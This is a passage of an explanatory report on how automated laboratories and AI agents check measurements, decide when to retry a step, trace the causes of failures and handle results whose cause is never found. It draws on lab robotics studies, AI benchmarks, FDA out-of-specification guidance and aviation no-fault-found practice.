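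When the trained model supervised simulated robots and suggested corrections, their success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points, depending on the task. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so the smallest gain is a single extra success. The largest gain was in pouring, from 8 successes to 12. The model's accuracy fell between one simulated scene and another, which suggests that a real laboratory would be harder.

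### Checking the measurement

A laboratory can still reject a bad measurement before the agent learns from it, mainly by using controls and reference samples. The software also needs a rule for results like the overnight campaign's yield of zero, which is a valid number but may come from a failed analysis.

A second check after the run can catch some faults that the live monitor missed. Setty and colleagues built a prototype that reviews every transfer more strictly once the run is over, when speed no longer matters, and it found a partial transfer of water that the live system had missed. They also propose using a camera above the plate to measure how much liquid reached each well, so that the system doesn't have to see through the tip.

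In some experiments, researchers can check the product directly. ProtoPilot's team designed 16 mutant versions of two genes, and sequencing confirmed 15 of them. Sequencing compares the DNA with the intended design letter by letter, so it would catch an error from almost any earlier step. An assay that measures only brightness or yield doesn't allow this comparison.

### When it is safe to try again

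When a check finds a fault, an agent will often retry the step. Some steps, such as closing an incubator door, have the same effect whether the robot does them once or twice, but adding liquid twice doubles the volume added.

Suppose a robot is meant to add 100 microlitres to a well but stops with an error after adding 60. Repeating the command brings the total to 160. The agent can correct the volume by adding another 40, but only if it knows that exactly 60 went in. Even then, a reaction may have begun with the wrong proportions, and the delay may have exceeded the protocol's time limit. Retrying can also do harm, as it did with the foaming protein solution at Genentech.

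*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for when a laboratory robot may retry a failed step. The conditions the step requires must still hold, the partial effects of the failed attempt must allow another one, and the robot must have attempts left. If a required condition no longer holds, the robot first tries to restore it. For example, when a machine fails to tighten the cap on a tube, the robot can repeat the step if the tube is still straight, but must first reposition a crooked one. Before continuing, the robot checks the sample, container, liquid and timing again. If there is no valid way to continue, it ends the run.

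Under this rule, the robot couldn't repeat the 100-microlitre transfer, because the 60 microlitres already in the well would make the total wrong. The condition about partial effects is also the hardest to check. If a robot can't see how much clear liquid left the tip, it can't reliably decide whether to retry.

Zhang and colleagues tested BioAgent with a real two-armed robot, which added liquid to a plate and loaded the plate into an incubator in one task and washed a plate in the other. The robot completed the first task in 33 of 50 runs with recovery and 27 of 50 without it. On the washing task, recovery runs succeeded 29 times, up from 20 without it. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but across both tasks the success rate was 15 percentage points higher with recovery, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29.

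A separate comparison, with 40 runs per setting, supports the same conclusion. Retries alone added two successes on the first task and five on the second. Also letting the robot restore conditions added four more on the first and two more on the second. Success meant completing the required steps within the protocol's limits, so a success shows that the robot handled the plates and liquids properly, but not that an assay would have given the right answer.

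Four of these 80 runs with full recovery completed every step but failed the final checks. An agent that counted completed commands would have recorded them as successes.

### Faults that pass every check

A run can pass all of these checks and still give a misleading result. If the hypothesis is wrong, the experiment will fail even if the equipment works perfectly, and no sensor will detect the cause.

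A degraded reagent can pass checks on its name, its position and its flow through the pipette. A positive control can reveal the problem if it uses reagent from the same bottle and the reagent has weakened enough to affect the control's result. A contaminated or mislabelled cell line is harder to detect because controls made from the same cells have the same problem. The laboratory has to test the cells themselves, for example by comparing their DNA with a reference profile.

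Even with perfect pipetting, an assay can also consistently measure the wrong thing, as the ATP assay did when it was used to estimate cell counts in the etoposide experiments.

Passing the checks should therefore make a negative result more convincing only as far as the checks cover the likely faults. In the earlier example, a drug still had a 15% chance of working after one negative result. If checks stop two-thirds of the faulty runs, a negative result from a run that passes lowers the chance to about 6%. But if the faults all come from weak reagents or wrong cells, the checks stop none of them, and the chance stays at 15%.

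## How is a cause traced, and how well do AI agents do it?

A run that passes every check but gives a misleading result still leaves evidence, including the trace, leftover reagents and readings from neighbouring plates. Root-cause analysis is a structured way of working back through such evidence to the conditions that produced a failure. Engineers and factory managers developed its best-known methods in the mid-twentieth century, and hospitals adopted them later. These methods organise what investigators already know or suspect, but finding out which suspicion is right usually takes another experiment.

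### Working back from a failed plate

Suppose a laboratory runs the same protein-synthesis assay every day, and one Tuesday its positive controls yield 30% less than usual. Investigators normally begin with a timeline. Here it shows that staff opened a new lot of lysate at 9:00. At 9:40 a robotic arm stopped because a plate was crooked in its holder, and the filled plate sat at room temperature for 25 minutes until someone freed the arm. The timeline rules out anything that happened after the yield measurement, but it can't show that an earlier event contributed to the drop, and it contains only what people and sensors recorded.

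In the five whys, a method associated with Toyota, the investigator asks why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on about five times. Suppose the team finds that the yield was low because the lysate had lost activity, and that it lost activity because it was left in the warm when the arm stopped. The arm stopped because the plate was crooked, and the plate was crooked because a technician had loaded it in a hurry. The team reminds the technicians to load plates carefully and closes the case. A colleague who had noticed the new lot might instead blame that lot for the lost activity and end up changing how the laboratory grows its bacteria. Both explanations sound convincing, although nobody has tested them.

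A fishbone diagram, which the Japanese engineer Kaoru Ishikawa popularised, makes it harder to settle on one chain too early. The team writes the problem at the head of the fish and lists possible causes along its ribs, usually under headings such as materials, machines, methods, measurement, people and environment. The new lot goes under materials and the stopped arm under machines. The measurement heading might prompt someone to ask about the plate reader, which neither chain of whys included. But the diagram doesn't show which causes are likely, or whether two must occur together to produce the problem.

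A fault tree does show this. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study a missile launch system. The tree starts from the unwanted event and splits it into possible causes, joined by gates. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. At an AND gate, all of them must be present. The low controls could mean that the plate made too little protein OR that the reader under-reported it. Too little protein could in turn mean that the new lot was unusually sensitive to warmth AND that the plate stood waiting. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, the two gates give

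AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If one lot in ten is sensitive and one plate in twenty waits too long, both problems occur together on 0.5% of plates, causing two or three failures in a campaign of 480. These failures would probably come close together, because each lot is used for many plates.

Teams mostly use failure mode and effects analysis before anything fails. They list how each step could go wrong, score each possibility from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a priority number. A clogged tip might score 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 and a weak lysate lot 6 × 3 × 8 = 144, so the team would deal with the lysate first, perhaps by testing each lot before use. The scores are judgements, and multiplying them can give a severe hazard a low priority. A rare but obvious fire might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 and come last, so a team has to treat severe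 hazards separately. After a failure, the team can use the list to look for the cause, though a cause that nobody thought of won't be on it.

### The trouble with a single root cause

Alan Card, a patient-safety researcher, argued in *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017) that hospitals should stop using the method. It leads investigators to follow one chain of causes when most accidents have several causes, and different teams can reach different "root" causes from the same facts. It also rests on the assumption that the most distant cause in the chain is the best place to act. In the plate example, the most distant cause is a hurried technician, but the laboratory could fix the problem much nearer the failure by discarding any plate that has waited too long.

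Mohammad Farhad Peerally and three colleagues criticized the method more broadly in *The problem with root cause analysis*, published the same year. They objected to the search for a single root cause and to the neat stories it produces. They also argued that investigations often end in weak remedies, such as retraining staff or reminding them of a rule, when changing the equipment would do more. Hospitals miss patterns across incidents because they tend to investigate each one separately.

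Defenders of the five whys usually say, reasonably, that a careful team can follow several branches and demand evidence for each answer, though such a team is more or less drawing a fault tree. Reformers have had a better answer on remedies. In 2015, the National Patient Safety Foundation in the United States published RCA², guidance that ranks remedies by strength and asks for at least one strong or intermediate remedy from each investigation. A reminder to load plates carefully would rank as weak. Software that rejects a plate after ten minutes of waiting would rank higher, because it works even when people are busy.

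None of this shows what actually caused the failure. A laboratory can find out more easily than a hospital because it can deliberately reproduce the failure.

### Changing one thing, then several

The simplest test is to replace one suspect component with a good one. It is safer to also put the suspect component into a run that otherwise works. If the fault moves with the component, the component is probably the cause, and if not, the cause is probably something else in the set-up. Swapping is possible only if the laboratory has kept some of the old lot, which is a good reason to keep some of every lot.

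One swap at a time can still mislead. Suppose the team repeats the Tuesday assay in all four combinations of lot and waiting time, with these yields as a percentage of normal:

| | Plate goes straight to the incubator | Plate waits 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Old lysate lot | 100 | 97 |
| New lysate lot | 98 | 70 |

One technician starts from the failed run, switches back to the old lot, sees the yield recover to 97, and blames the new lot. Another keeps the new lot but removes the wait, sees the yield recover to 98, and blames the wait. A third starts from a good run, makes each change separately, and concludes that both are harmless. All three measured correctly, but the new lot and the wait do serious damage only in combination, which statisticians call an interaction. Detecting it requires testing all four combinations of lot and wait.

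Testing every combination of seven suspected causes would take 2⁷ = 128 runs. A fractional factorial design, which statisticians developed in the 1940s, screens all seven in eight runs. In the table below, an X marks a component that differs from normal. For simplicity, the yield is 70 when the new lysate and the wait occur together and 100 otherwise.

| Run | New lysate | Wait | New DNA | New plates | New buffer | Other incubator | Other dispenser | Yield |
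|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | X | X | X | – | 100 |
| 2 | X | – | – | – | – | X | X | 100 |
| 3 | – | X | – | – | X | – | X | 100 |
| 4 | X | X | – | X | – | – | – | 70 |
| 5 | – | – | X | X | – | – | X | 100 |
| 6 | X | – | X | – | X | – | – | 100 |
| 7 | – | X | X | – | – | X | – | 100 |
| 8 | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | 70 |

Each component differs from normal in four runs, and in those four runs every other component differs exactly twice. The team can therefore compare the average of the four runs with a change against the average of the four without it, and the effects of the other components cancel out. If only the new lysate had an effect, and it lowered the result by 30 points, its two averages would differ by 30 and the two averages for every other component would be equal.

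Every comparison uses all eight runs. If the team instead ran one reference and seven single swaps, each comparison would use only two runs and its standard error would be twice as large. Even with all eight runs in each comparison, the standard error is about 12 points with one well per run, or 6 points with four independent wells per run, at the 17% variation that Ginkgo's staff eventually reached.

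With this shortcut, investigators can't reliably tell interactions from single causes. In this example, the average yield is 15 points lower with each of the three changes (the new lysate, the wait and the new plates), although the plates are harmless. Runs 4 and 8 are the only ones that combine any two of the changes, and both combine all three, so the results can't show which pair is responsible.

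The same thing happens throughout the design. Seven components form 21 pairs, and each component's effect is mixed up with the interactions of three of them. For the plates, these are lysate and wait, buffer and incubator, and DNA and dispenser. The team could find the responsible pair with three more runs, each changing one of these pairs and keeping everything else normal. The total of eleven runs is still far fewer than 128, but the method fails if the real cause isn't among the seven components.

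### Two pipetting faults at Google

Delley and colleagues built software called VERID that lets AI agents trace causes in this way. It keeps a running model of every plate, tip and liquid volume on a robot's deck. It also puts the commands, video and instrument readings on one timeline, so that anyone can look up what the robot was doing when a particular well went wrong. The team described three test cases in October 2026, all using food colouring in water.

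The first was the dilution series in which each step diluted the dye by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 (1.6 to 1.8 for the blue dye) instead of 2. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched a video taken through the side of the clear plate and found two mechanical causes. The robot was dispensing, mixing and drawing up liquid at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, so about 68–70% of the dye moved on at each step instead of 50%. That is enough to explain a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Some tips were also pressing against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. In the video, no dye came out of a blocked tip until the robot lifted it.

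The agent's guess was partly right, since a layer of dense dye is a mixing problem. But the guess didn't explain why the dye was poorly mixed, and more mixing at the same height might have achieved little. Once the agent knew why, it raised the tips 1.5 millimetres off the floor and mixed by drawing liquid from near the bottom and releasing it near the top. The average dilution factors rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. Because the agent changed the height and the mixing together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The remaining error is small at each step but accumulates. At a constant factor of 1.92, the dye would be about 50% too concentrated after ten steps.

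In another experiment, a workaround caused the fault. The agent had to dilute four concentrated dyes in long troughs, and planned to lower all eight pipette channels into a trough at once. VERID's simulation rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. So the agent stirred with seven tips and left the tip on channel 8 dry. When it measured the dyes, channel 8 read 28–47% lower than the others. Neighbouring dilution levels also disagreed by 15–20%.

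Channel 8 looked defective, and an investigator using the five whys would probably have started by asking why it delivered too little. The agent stopped the protocol and designed a set of swaps across eight columns of a plate. When all eight tips started dry, the channels delivered equal amounts. When the agent stirred with channels 1–7 again, leaving channel 8 dry, channel 8 again read about 28% low. The agent then stirred with channels 2–8, leaving channel 1 dry, and channel 8 recovered while channel 1 read 29% low.

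The deficit had moved with the dry tip. The dry tip's reading also matched those from the test in which every tip was dry, so channel 8 had been correct from the start and the other seven had delivered too much. Stirring had coated the insides of their tips with concentrated dye, which washed out in the next well and added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12.

The same extra 4.9 microlitres accounts for most of the disagreement between dilution levels. A well that should have received 24 microlitres got 28.9, and one that should have received 12 got 16.9. The ratio between the two volumes was therefore 1.71 instead of 2, or 14.5% too low. The diagnosis is more convincing because one quantity explains two symptoms. An operator helped decide which problems were worth pursuing, but the agent found this cause by itself.

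For the last case, Delley and colleagues removed the operator. A program prepared four hidden mixtures of two dyes each, and an agent had to identify them with one 96-well plate, a limited supply of tips and an overhead camera. The team scored how far the agent's stated probabilities were from the true composition, with zero as a perfect score. One agent's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four cycles of experiments. It had been adding concentrated dye in amounts too small for the robot to measure precisely, and the dye overloaded the camera's red channel. The agent worked out both problems from the poor fit of its curves and wrote them down. A later agent that received these notes scored 58 on a new set of mixtures.

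Agents that had to plan everything in a single cycle scored 142 on the earlier mixtures and 162 on the later ones, so passing on notes didn't help them. Some of the improvement from 307 to 58 may be luck, because there were so few attempts and they were on two different sets of mixtures.

Dyed water is about the easiest liquid to trace a fault in. The agent knew what factor to expect, and the operator could see the colour on video. A new enzyme assay has no expected value, its reagents are mostly colourless, and protein solutions can foam, as Genentech's did. The team chose dyes to test liquid handling without the complications of biology.

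Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (2026) reports that Google's agents have also found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes the system's search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin. At one point the system seemed to have found a better candidate, but added controls showed that the candidate didn't recognise myoglobin. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Exposing a false success like this is easier than explaining a failure. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still check the sequences and plans and watch the robots.

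### Failed chemistry or failed detection?

*La Agente Óptima* reports that after the flow-chemistry campaign began with a yield of exactly zero, the operator asked the agent to find out whether the reaction had failed or the instrument had missed the product. The instrument used nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows fluorine-containing molecules as peaks at characteristic positions. The software had passed on only the final yield, so the agent found the raw measurement on the laboratory's computer and analysed the spectrum itself.

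The agent first confirmed that the instrument had completed the intended 32 scans, and estimated the background noise. It found a strong peak at −76.5 parts per million, probably from a compound related to the fluorine reagent. It found only noise between −61 and −55 parts per million, where the product should have appeared. The strong peak was an accidental positive control, because it showed that the instrument could detect fluorine in that sample. The agent concluded that the zero result was real.

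This narrowed the search but did not identify the cause. The recipe may have been poor, or a pump may have failed to deliver the catalyst, and in either case the spectrum would show no product. The agent could investigate this far only because the laboratory had kept the raw data.

The agent also ran a supervising program that would stop the campaign after five zero yields or missing peaks in a row, on the assumption that such a streak pointed to a broken instrument. How well this works depends on how common genuine zeros are. The agent's campaign had two in 23 experiments, so five in a row would be very suspicious. An earlier human-directed campaign on the same reaction had 27 in 50. At that rate, if results are independent, any five consecutive experiments on a working instrument have a nearly 5% chance of all yielding zero.

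In the agent's other physical campaign, the agent found one cause and a person found another. The agent was adjusting a mixture of ethanol and detergent so that a droplet would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. Its program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, the worst possible result. After it recorded 180° for a recipe that the robot couldn't mix, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later measurements failed at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, and the program recorded those as 180° too.

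When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement is missing data, not a bad result. It proposed a new campaign that kept the 18 valid measurements and retried any that failed. But it didn't discover why the two measurements had failed. The experimenter traced the failures to a backlight that had shifted slightly, which stopped the software from following the droplet's outline. The agent could find mistakes in its own code and records, but it couldn't observe the backlight. During the campaign, the instrument sent it only a missing value, and nobody told it about the backlight.

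### Finding the faulty step in a log

Software failures are a simpler test than laboratory failures, because a log can contain nearly everything that happened. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People marked which agent had caused each failure and at which step. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The models in the study included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are now well behind the best models, so the scores don't show what agents can do in late 2026.

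Identifying which agent caused a failure is much easier than identifying which step caused it. A laboratory supervisor who knows that the liquid handler was responsible still has to find out which of several hundred transfers went wrong.

In a more recent test involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*) gave language models the methods that human investigators use. One AI analyst builds fault trees. Another uses the five whys, a fishbone diagram and a comparison of where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't. Others trace the code and its recent changes. The analysts work in separate sessions, and explanations that several of them reach rank higher.

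The design addresses a weakness similar to the one Card described. In early trials, a single agent tended to settle on the first plausible explanation, or on whatever the person reporting the incident had suggested. Seegers and colleagues cite a study by Riddell and colleagues that found the same problem in 48,000 simulated diagnoses, where agents rarely abandoned an early theory even when later evidence contradicted it. The Volvo system therefore removes the reporter's theory from the incident description and gives that theory to only one analyst, who looks for evidence for and against it.

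The system listed the faulty file among its top three explanations for ten of 12 past incidents, compared with eight for a single agent with the same model and tools. Twelve incidents are too few to be sure this difference is real. The system cost $8.69 per incident, and the single agent cost $0.94. Hiding the reporter's theory had mixed effects. The single agent followed a misleading theory in one case, but in another, only the analyst shown the theory reached a fully correct explanation.

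The investigators disagreed more about explanations than about locations. Two Volvo experts, who knew how engineers had fixed each fault, judged whether any of the system's top three explanations was acceptable. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases the system found the right file, but neither expert accepted its account of what had gone wrong. If two experts can't agree on a diagnosis even when they know the repair, a score for an agent's diagnosis of a wet-lab experiment will depend heavily on who marks it.

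### Reading results and choosing the next test

To trace a cause in a laboratory, an agent has to read messy data correctly and then choose an experiment that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a test of the first skill. Its 100 tasks use raw data from routine work, including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points at a high reasoning setting, up from 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

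That is fast progress, but the remaining errors could still lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw two patterns of DNA bands but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies on a plate and counted some empty spots as colonies, which made its total about 12% too high. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the 12% figure understates how many mistakes it made. DeepTech深科技 reports that OpenAI lists interpreting images and checking controls among the skills that still need work.

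Choosing the next experiment seems harder. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics records. They gave each agent what the laboratory knew at the time, required it to commit to a next step, and marked that step against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three models met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

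After a one-sentence hint, agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so part of the difficulty is noticing which fact matters. A supervisor could supply such hints. The scores may be somewhat harsh, because the criteria follow what the laboratory decided and a sensible alternative could lose points. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the benchmark comes from Gamow Labs, a company looking for partners in this field.

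AI Scientists' Last Exam, released by an international group, comes closest to testing diagnosis on real equipment. DeepTech深科技 reports that the group connected seven language models to two automated laboratories, where they ran 4,079 experiments. In some runs, the organisers secretly introduced a pipetting error partway through. The models got back to their target in 12 of the 20 runs that the error affected. Gemini, which had the best score for optimisation in the laboratory, did not recover in any of its three runs.

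In one of these runs, Claude did the right test. It repeated an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But its calculations still mixed data from before and after the change, and it recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also noticed that its results no longer agreed, but attributed this to instability or noise and never recovered. Most of the optimisation tasks allowed only 12 rounds, so each repeat of an old recipe left one fewer round for trying a new one.

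An agent can reach its target again without diagnosing what went wrong. If a pipette delivers 10% too little of one ingredient, the agent can compensate by asking for more of it, without learning that the pipette is at fault. The recipe it reports will then be wrong for laboratories whose pipettes are accurate.

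## What should happen when no cause is found?

A laboratory that can't trace a fault still has to decide whether to use the result, repeat the run or stop. Drug manufacturers and airlines face the same problem, and both work under written rules about what people may do with a result while its cause is unknown.

### A failed drug test with no explanation

US law requires drug manufacturers to investigate every test result that falls outside the limits for a medicine, for example when a tablet contains too little of the active ingredient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives non-binding advice on these investigations in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, which it issued in 2006 and revised in 2022. The revision updated the terminology and clarified the advice on outliers and averages, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA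 Revises 2006 Guidance*. The guidance covers chemical tests but not biological assays, which vary more, so a biology laboratory can use its reasoning but not its numbers.

The investigation begins in the laboratory, where the analyst keeps the test solutions and tells a supervisor, who checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference standards. While the solutions still exist, the supervisor can use them to test an explanation, for example by injecting the same solution again to see whether the instrument had briefly malfunctioned. The company may invalidate the original result only if it documents an event that could reasonably have caused it. An analyst who spills a sample should record the spill immediately and stop the test, because after seeing the result it would be tempting to keep a good one and blame the spill for a bad one.

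If nobody finds a laboratory error, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, leads a full investigation. It reviews the production records, checks whether the problem has occurred before and may order retests of the same sample, often by a second analyst. The company should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results.

The original result should not be averaged with the retests, because the average can hide a problem. Suppose the limits are 90% and 110% of the labelled amount. An original result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which is acceptable, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable.

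Sometimes the investigation finds no cause and the retests don't confirm the bad result. In the FDA's example, a batch first measures 89.5%, and seven retests then give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. Nobody finds an error in the laboratory or anything unusual in production. The standard deviation of the retests is about 0.1 points, so ordinary noise can't explain a gap of 9.5 points.

The quality unit might still release the batch, but the failed result stays on record and counts in the decision. The FDA doesn't let the company use an outlier test to discard the result, because such a test shows how far a reading is from the others but not why it differs. If the company concludes that an unidentified laboratory error caused the failure, it should also follow up to keep the error from recurring.

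### Testing until something passes

If a batch fails half of its tests on average, a company that tests it five times and accepts any single pass will approve it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". BioPharm International attributes the misuse of retests and averages partly to poor training in mathematics and partly to unethical efforts to avoid discarding batches.

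The best-known ruling on the subject came from a lawsuit that the US government brought against the manufacturer Barr Laboratories in 1992. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, decided in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey in February 1993, Judge Wolin accepted neither side's rule. The government wanted a company to reject a batch after a single failing result that it couldn't invalidate, which the judge considered extreme. He required a company to look for the cause of an analyst's error, but thought it unrealistic to expect the company always to find it.

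Barr's own rule was too lenient. When an investigation of a chemical test was inconclusive, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits. Results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass against a minimum of 90. The judge required more testing in such cases, with an end point fixed beforehand. A company also had to keep results it could not explain in the data it used to show that its manufacturing process was reliable.

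A footnote in the ruling, which cites an FDA inspector's testimony, suggests that three passes out of four or five out of six can't overcome a failing result, but that seven out of eight possibly can. The FDA's later example also has a ratio of seven out of eight. The table shows the effect of different rules on two invented batches that have each failed once. The bad batch fails half its tests, and the sound one fails 2%.

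| Retests | Bad batch passes at least one | Bad batch passes all | Sound batch passes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% | 94% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 90% |
| 7 | 99% | 0.8% | 87% |

Extra retests give a bad batch more chances to pass if one pass is enough. Requiring every retest to pass makes each extra retest another chance to catch a bad batch, but seven retests would also reject 13% of the sound batches that had failed once by chance. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, which they aren't if all seven retests use the same faulty reference standard.

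BioPharm International complains that "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. The criticism has some force when applied to the footnote, which gives no calculation even though the right number of retests depends on how often a particular test gives a wrong result. But the judge declined to set a single number for all cases and left it to scientific judgement.

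### Aircraft parts with no fault found

Aircraft mechanics often receive reports of faults that they can't reproduce. The industry calls these cases "no fault found" and has had a common procedure for reducing them since ARINC published its *Guidelines for The Reduction of No Fault Found (NFF)* in 2008. *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports that most engineers in aircraft electronics put the share of such cases at 30% to 50%. In its worst-case example, a fleet sends one type of unit for repair 100 times a year at £10,000 each, and no fault is found half the time, which wastes £500,000 a year.

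A clean test doesn't prove that a part is sound. Hockley and Lacey (2017), in *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force*, interviewed more than 70 maintenance staff, who pointed out that tests on the ground can't reproduce the vibration, temperature and altitude of flight. Khan and colleagues suggest the name "fault not found" because "no fault found" implies that there was probably nothing wrong.

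Airbus (2022) describes what can happen when crews treat an unconfirmed fault as harmless. On several flights, an A320 displayed a warning about a fault in one of its flight-control computers. Mechanics couldn't reproduce the fault on the ground, so each time they reset the computer, which cleared the warning but didn't fix the fault, and returned the aircraft to service. Then a second computer developed a similar fault. Together they disabled most of the automatic protections that keep the aircraft within safe limits, but the crew landed safely.

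Airbus recommends that after a fault occurs three times, mechanics work through the full procedure for isolating it, even if they still can't confirm it. A laboratory that logs every retry could apply the same rule to errors that an agent clears by retrying.

AviationPros' *Component No Fault Found* defines a "rogue unit" as an aircraft component that keeps failing after short periods of service, always with the same fault, and whose replacement solves the problem. Such parts pass the workshop's tests. Airlines and workshops often set a threshold for identifying them, and Aviation Suppliers Association's *Chronic or Rogue Parts* gives the example of three removals in six months. AviationPros' *Rogue Units* explains that unless somebody removes these parts from circulation, they accumulate in the stock of spares, because good parts stay on the aircraft while bad ones return to the shelf. Doubtful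 bottles of reagent could accumulate in the same way if laboratory staff keep putting them back in the fridge.

Tracking unexplained failures only works if the records identify the individual part involved. Suppose a liquid handler with eight channels has one unexplained failure a month on average, spread evenly across the channels. Three or more failures will occur by chance in about 8% of months, but three or more on the same channel will occur by chance in only about 0.2%. Three failures on one channel in a month are therefore good evidence that the channel is faulty, even if it passes every test.

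Staff also have to record honestly when they find no fault. Hockley and Lacey found that some staff avoided writing "no fault found" because it felt like admitting defeat, and used phrases such as "tested satis" instead, so managers underestimated the problem. At one repair facility, a local database that tracked each unit's visits let staff identify and quarantine rogue units.

### How one artefact spreads

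In drug screening, an artefact is a false signal that comes from the test rather than the effect it is meant to detect. For example, a compound that glows by itself can look active in a test that measures light. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are active, and the test detects 80% of the active ones. If an artefact makes 2% of the 990 inactive candidates look active, the screen produces 8 real hits and about 20 false ones, so 71% of the hits are false.

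The value of a retest depends on whether the artefact recurs. If it occurs at random, only 2% of the false hits will pass again, along with 80% of the real ones, and about 6% of the remaining hits will be false. If it always recurs, every false hit will pass again, so the retest will remove only real hits and the share of false hits will rise to 76%.

| Share of artefacts that recur | Real hits left | False hits left | False share of hits |
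|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6% |
| One in ten | 6.4 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Half | 6.4 | 10.1 | 61% |
| All | 6.4 | 19.8 | 76% |

Even if only one artefact in ten recurs, more than a quarter of the confirmed hits are false. A supervisor who doesn't know the cause usually doesn't know how often artefacts recur either, which is a good reason to retest with a different method.

If an agent picks three of the original hits at random and designs 100 variants of each, there is about a 35% chance that all three hits are false. The second round would then test only variants of inactive compounds. If the artefact comes from the chemical structure, as a glow does, many of the variants will share it, and the second round will seem to confirm the first.

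Chen and colleagues warn that an overconfident model can repeatedly choose experiments that it rates as promising but that fail because of noise or an unmeasured factor. An agent can also introduce an error without touching an instrument. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts, and then carried on.

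### Three kinds of failed result

In their review of experiments in space, Wang and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that an automated laboratory might record as the same low score. A valid negative result means the experiment worked and showed that the idea didn't. An invalid measurement can't support the claim someone wants to base on it. An operational failure, such as a blocked line, means the laboratory didn't carry out the experiment as planned.

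If software treats all three as poor results, as it did in the droplet campaign, it learns to avoid conditions that may be good. The opposite mistake is to blame the equipment for every disappointing result, which throws away evidence that an idea doesn't work.

When nobody finds the cause, a result may not clearly fit any of the three categories. It then needs its own label, like the "inconclusive" class in the A-Lab's correction.

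| Result | Example | What the model that chooses experiments should get |
|---|---|---|
| Valid negative | A recipe yields nothing, but the positive control works | The zero, as an ordinary measurement |
| Invalid measurement | The software reads the wrong well | A missing value |
| Operational failure | The robot drops the vial | A missing value and a note of what failed |
| Unresolved | Recipe and control both yield nothing, for no known reason | A missing value or a very uncertain one, until a repeat |

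Some operational failures are informative. Chen and colleagues recommend using failed trials to update a separate model of which experiments are feasible. If a thick mixture clogs the dispenser, the agent should learn to avoid similar mixtures, but it should not draw conclusions about mixtures from a dropped vial.

Software can prevent some results from ending up in the wrong category. In *La Agente Óptima*'s droplet system, messages to and from the instrument carried no identification numbers, so the system could have assigned a reading to the wrong recipe. To prevent this, it ran one experiment at a time and accepted a reading only if the recipe returned with it matched the one it had sent.

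Repairing the equipment doesn't necessarily make the run valid. Wang and colleagues give the example of restoring a flow of liquid after an interruption. The sample may not have had the intended exposure, so the laboratory may still have to declare the run invalid.

### Quarantine, uncertainty and rollback

The mildest response is to quarantine the data, which means keeping them but not letting the agent learn from them or the team draw conclusions from them. A laboratory that sets aside every result since the last good reference check already does this. The FDA gives similar advice for chemical tests and adds that staff should look for the cause before deciding whether to use data from before the suspect period. A laboratory that runs a reference after every 20 samples may have to quarantine 20 samples each time a check fails, and running references more often would reduce that number.

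A side effect of quarantine is that the software may propose the same experiment again, because it no longer has the result. Repeating the experiment is useful if the failure was due to chance, but if the recipe itself caused the failure, the laboratory could repeat it indefinitely.

Another option is to let the model use the data but tell it that they are uncertain. A common way to combine readings is to weight each one by 1/s², where s is its standard deviation:

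estimate = Σ(x/s²) / Σ(1/s²)

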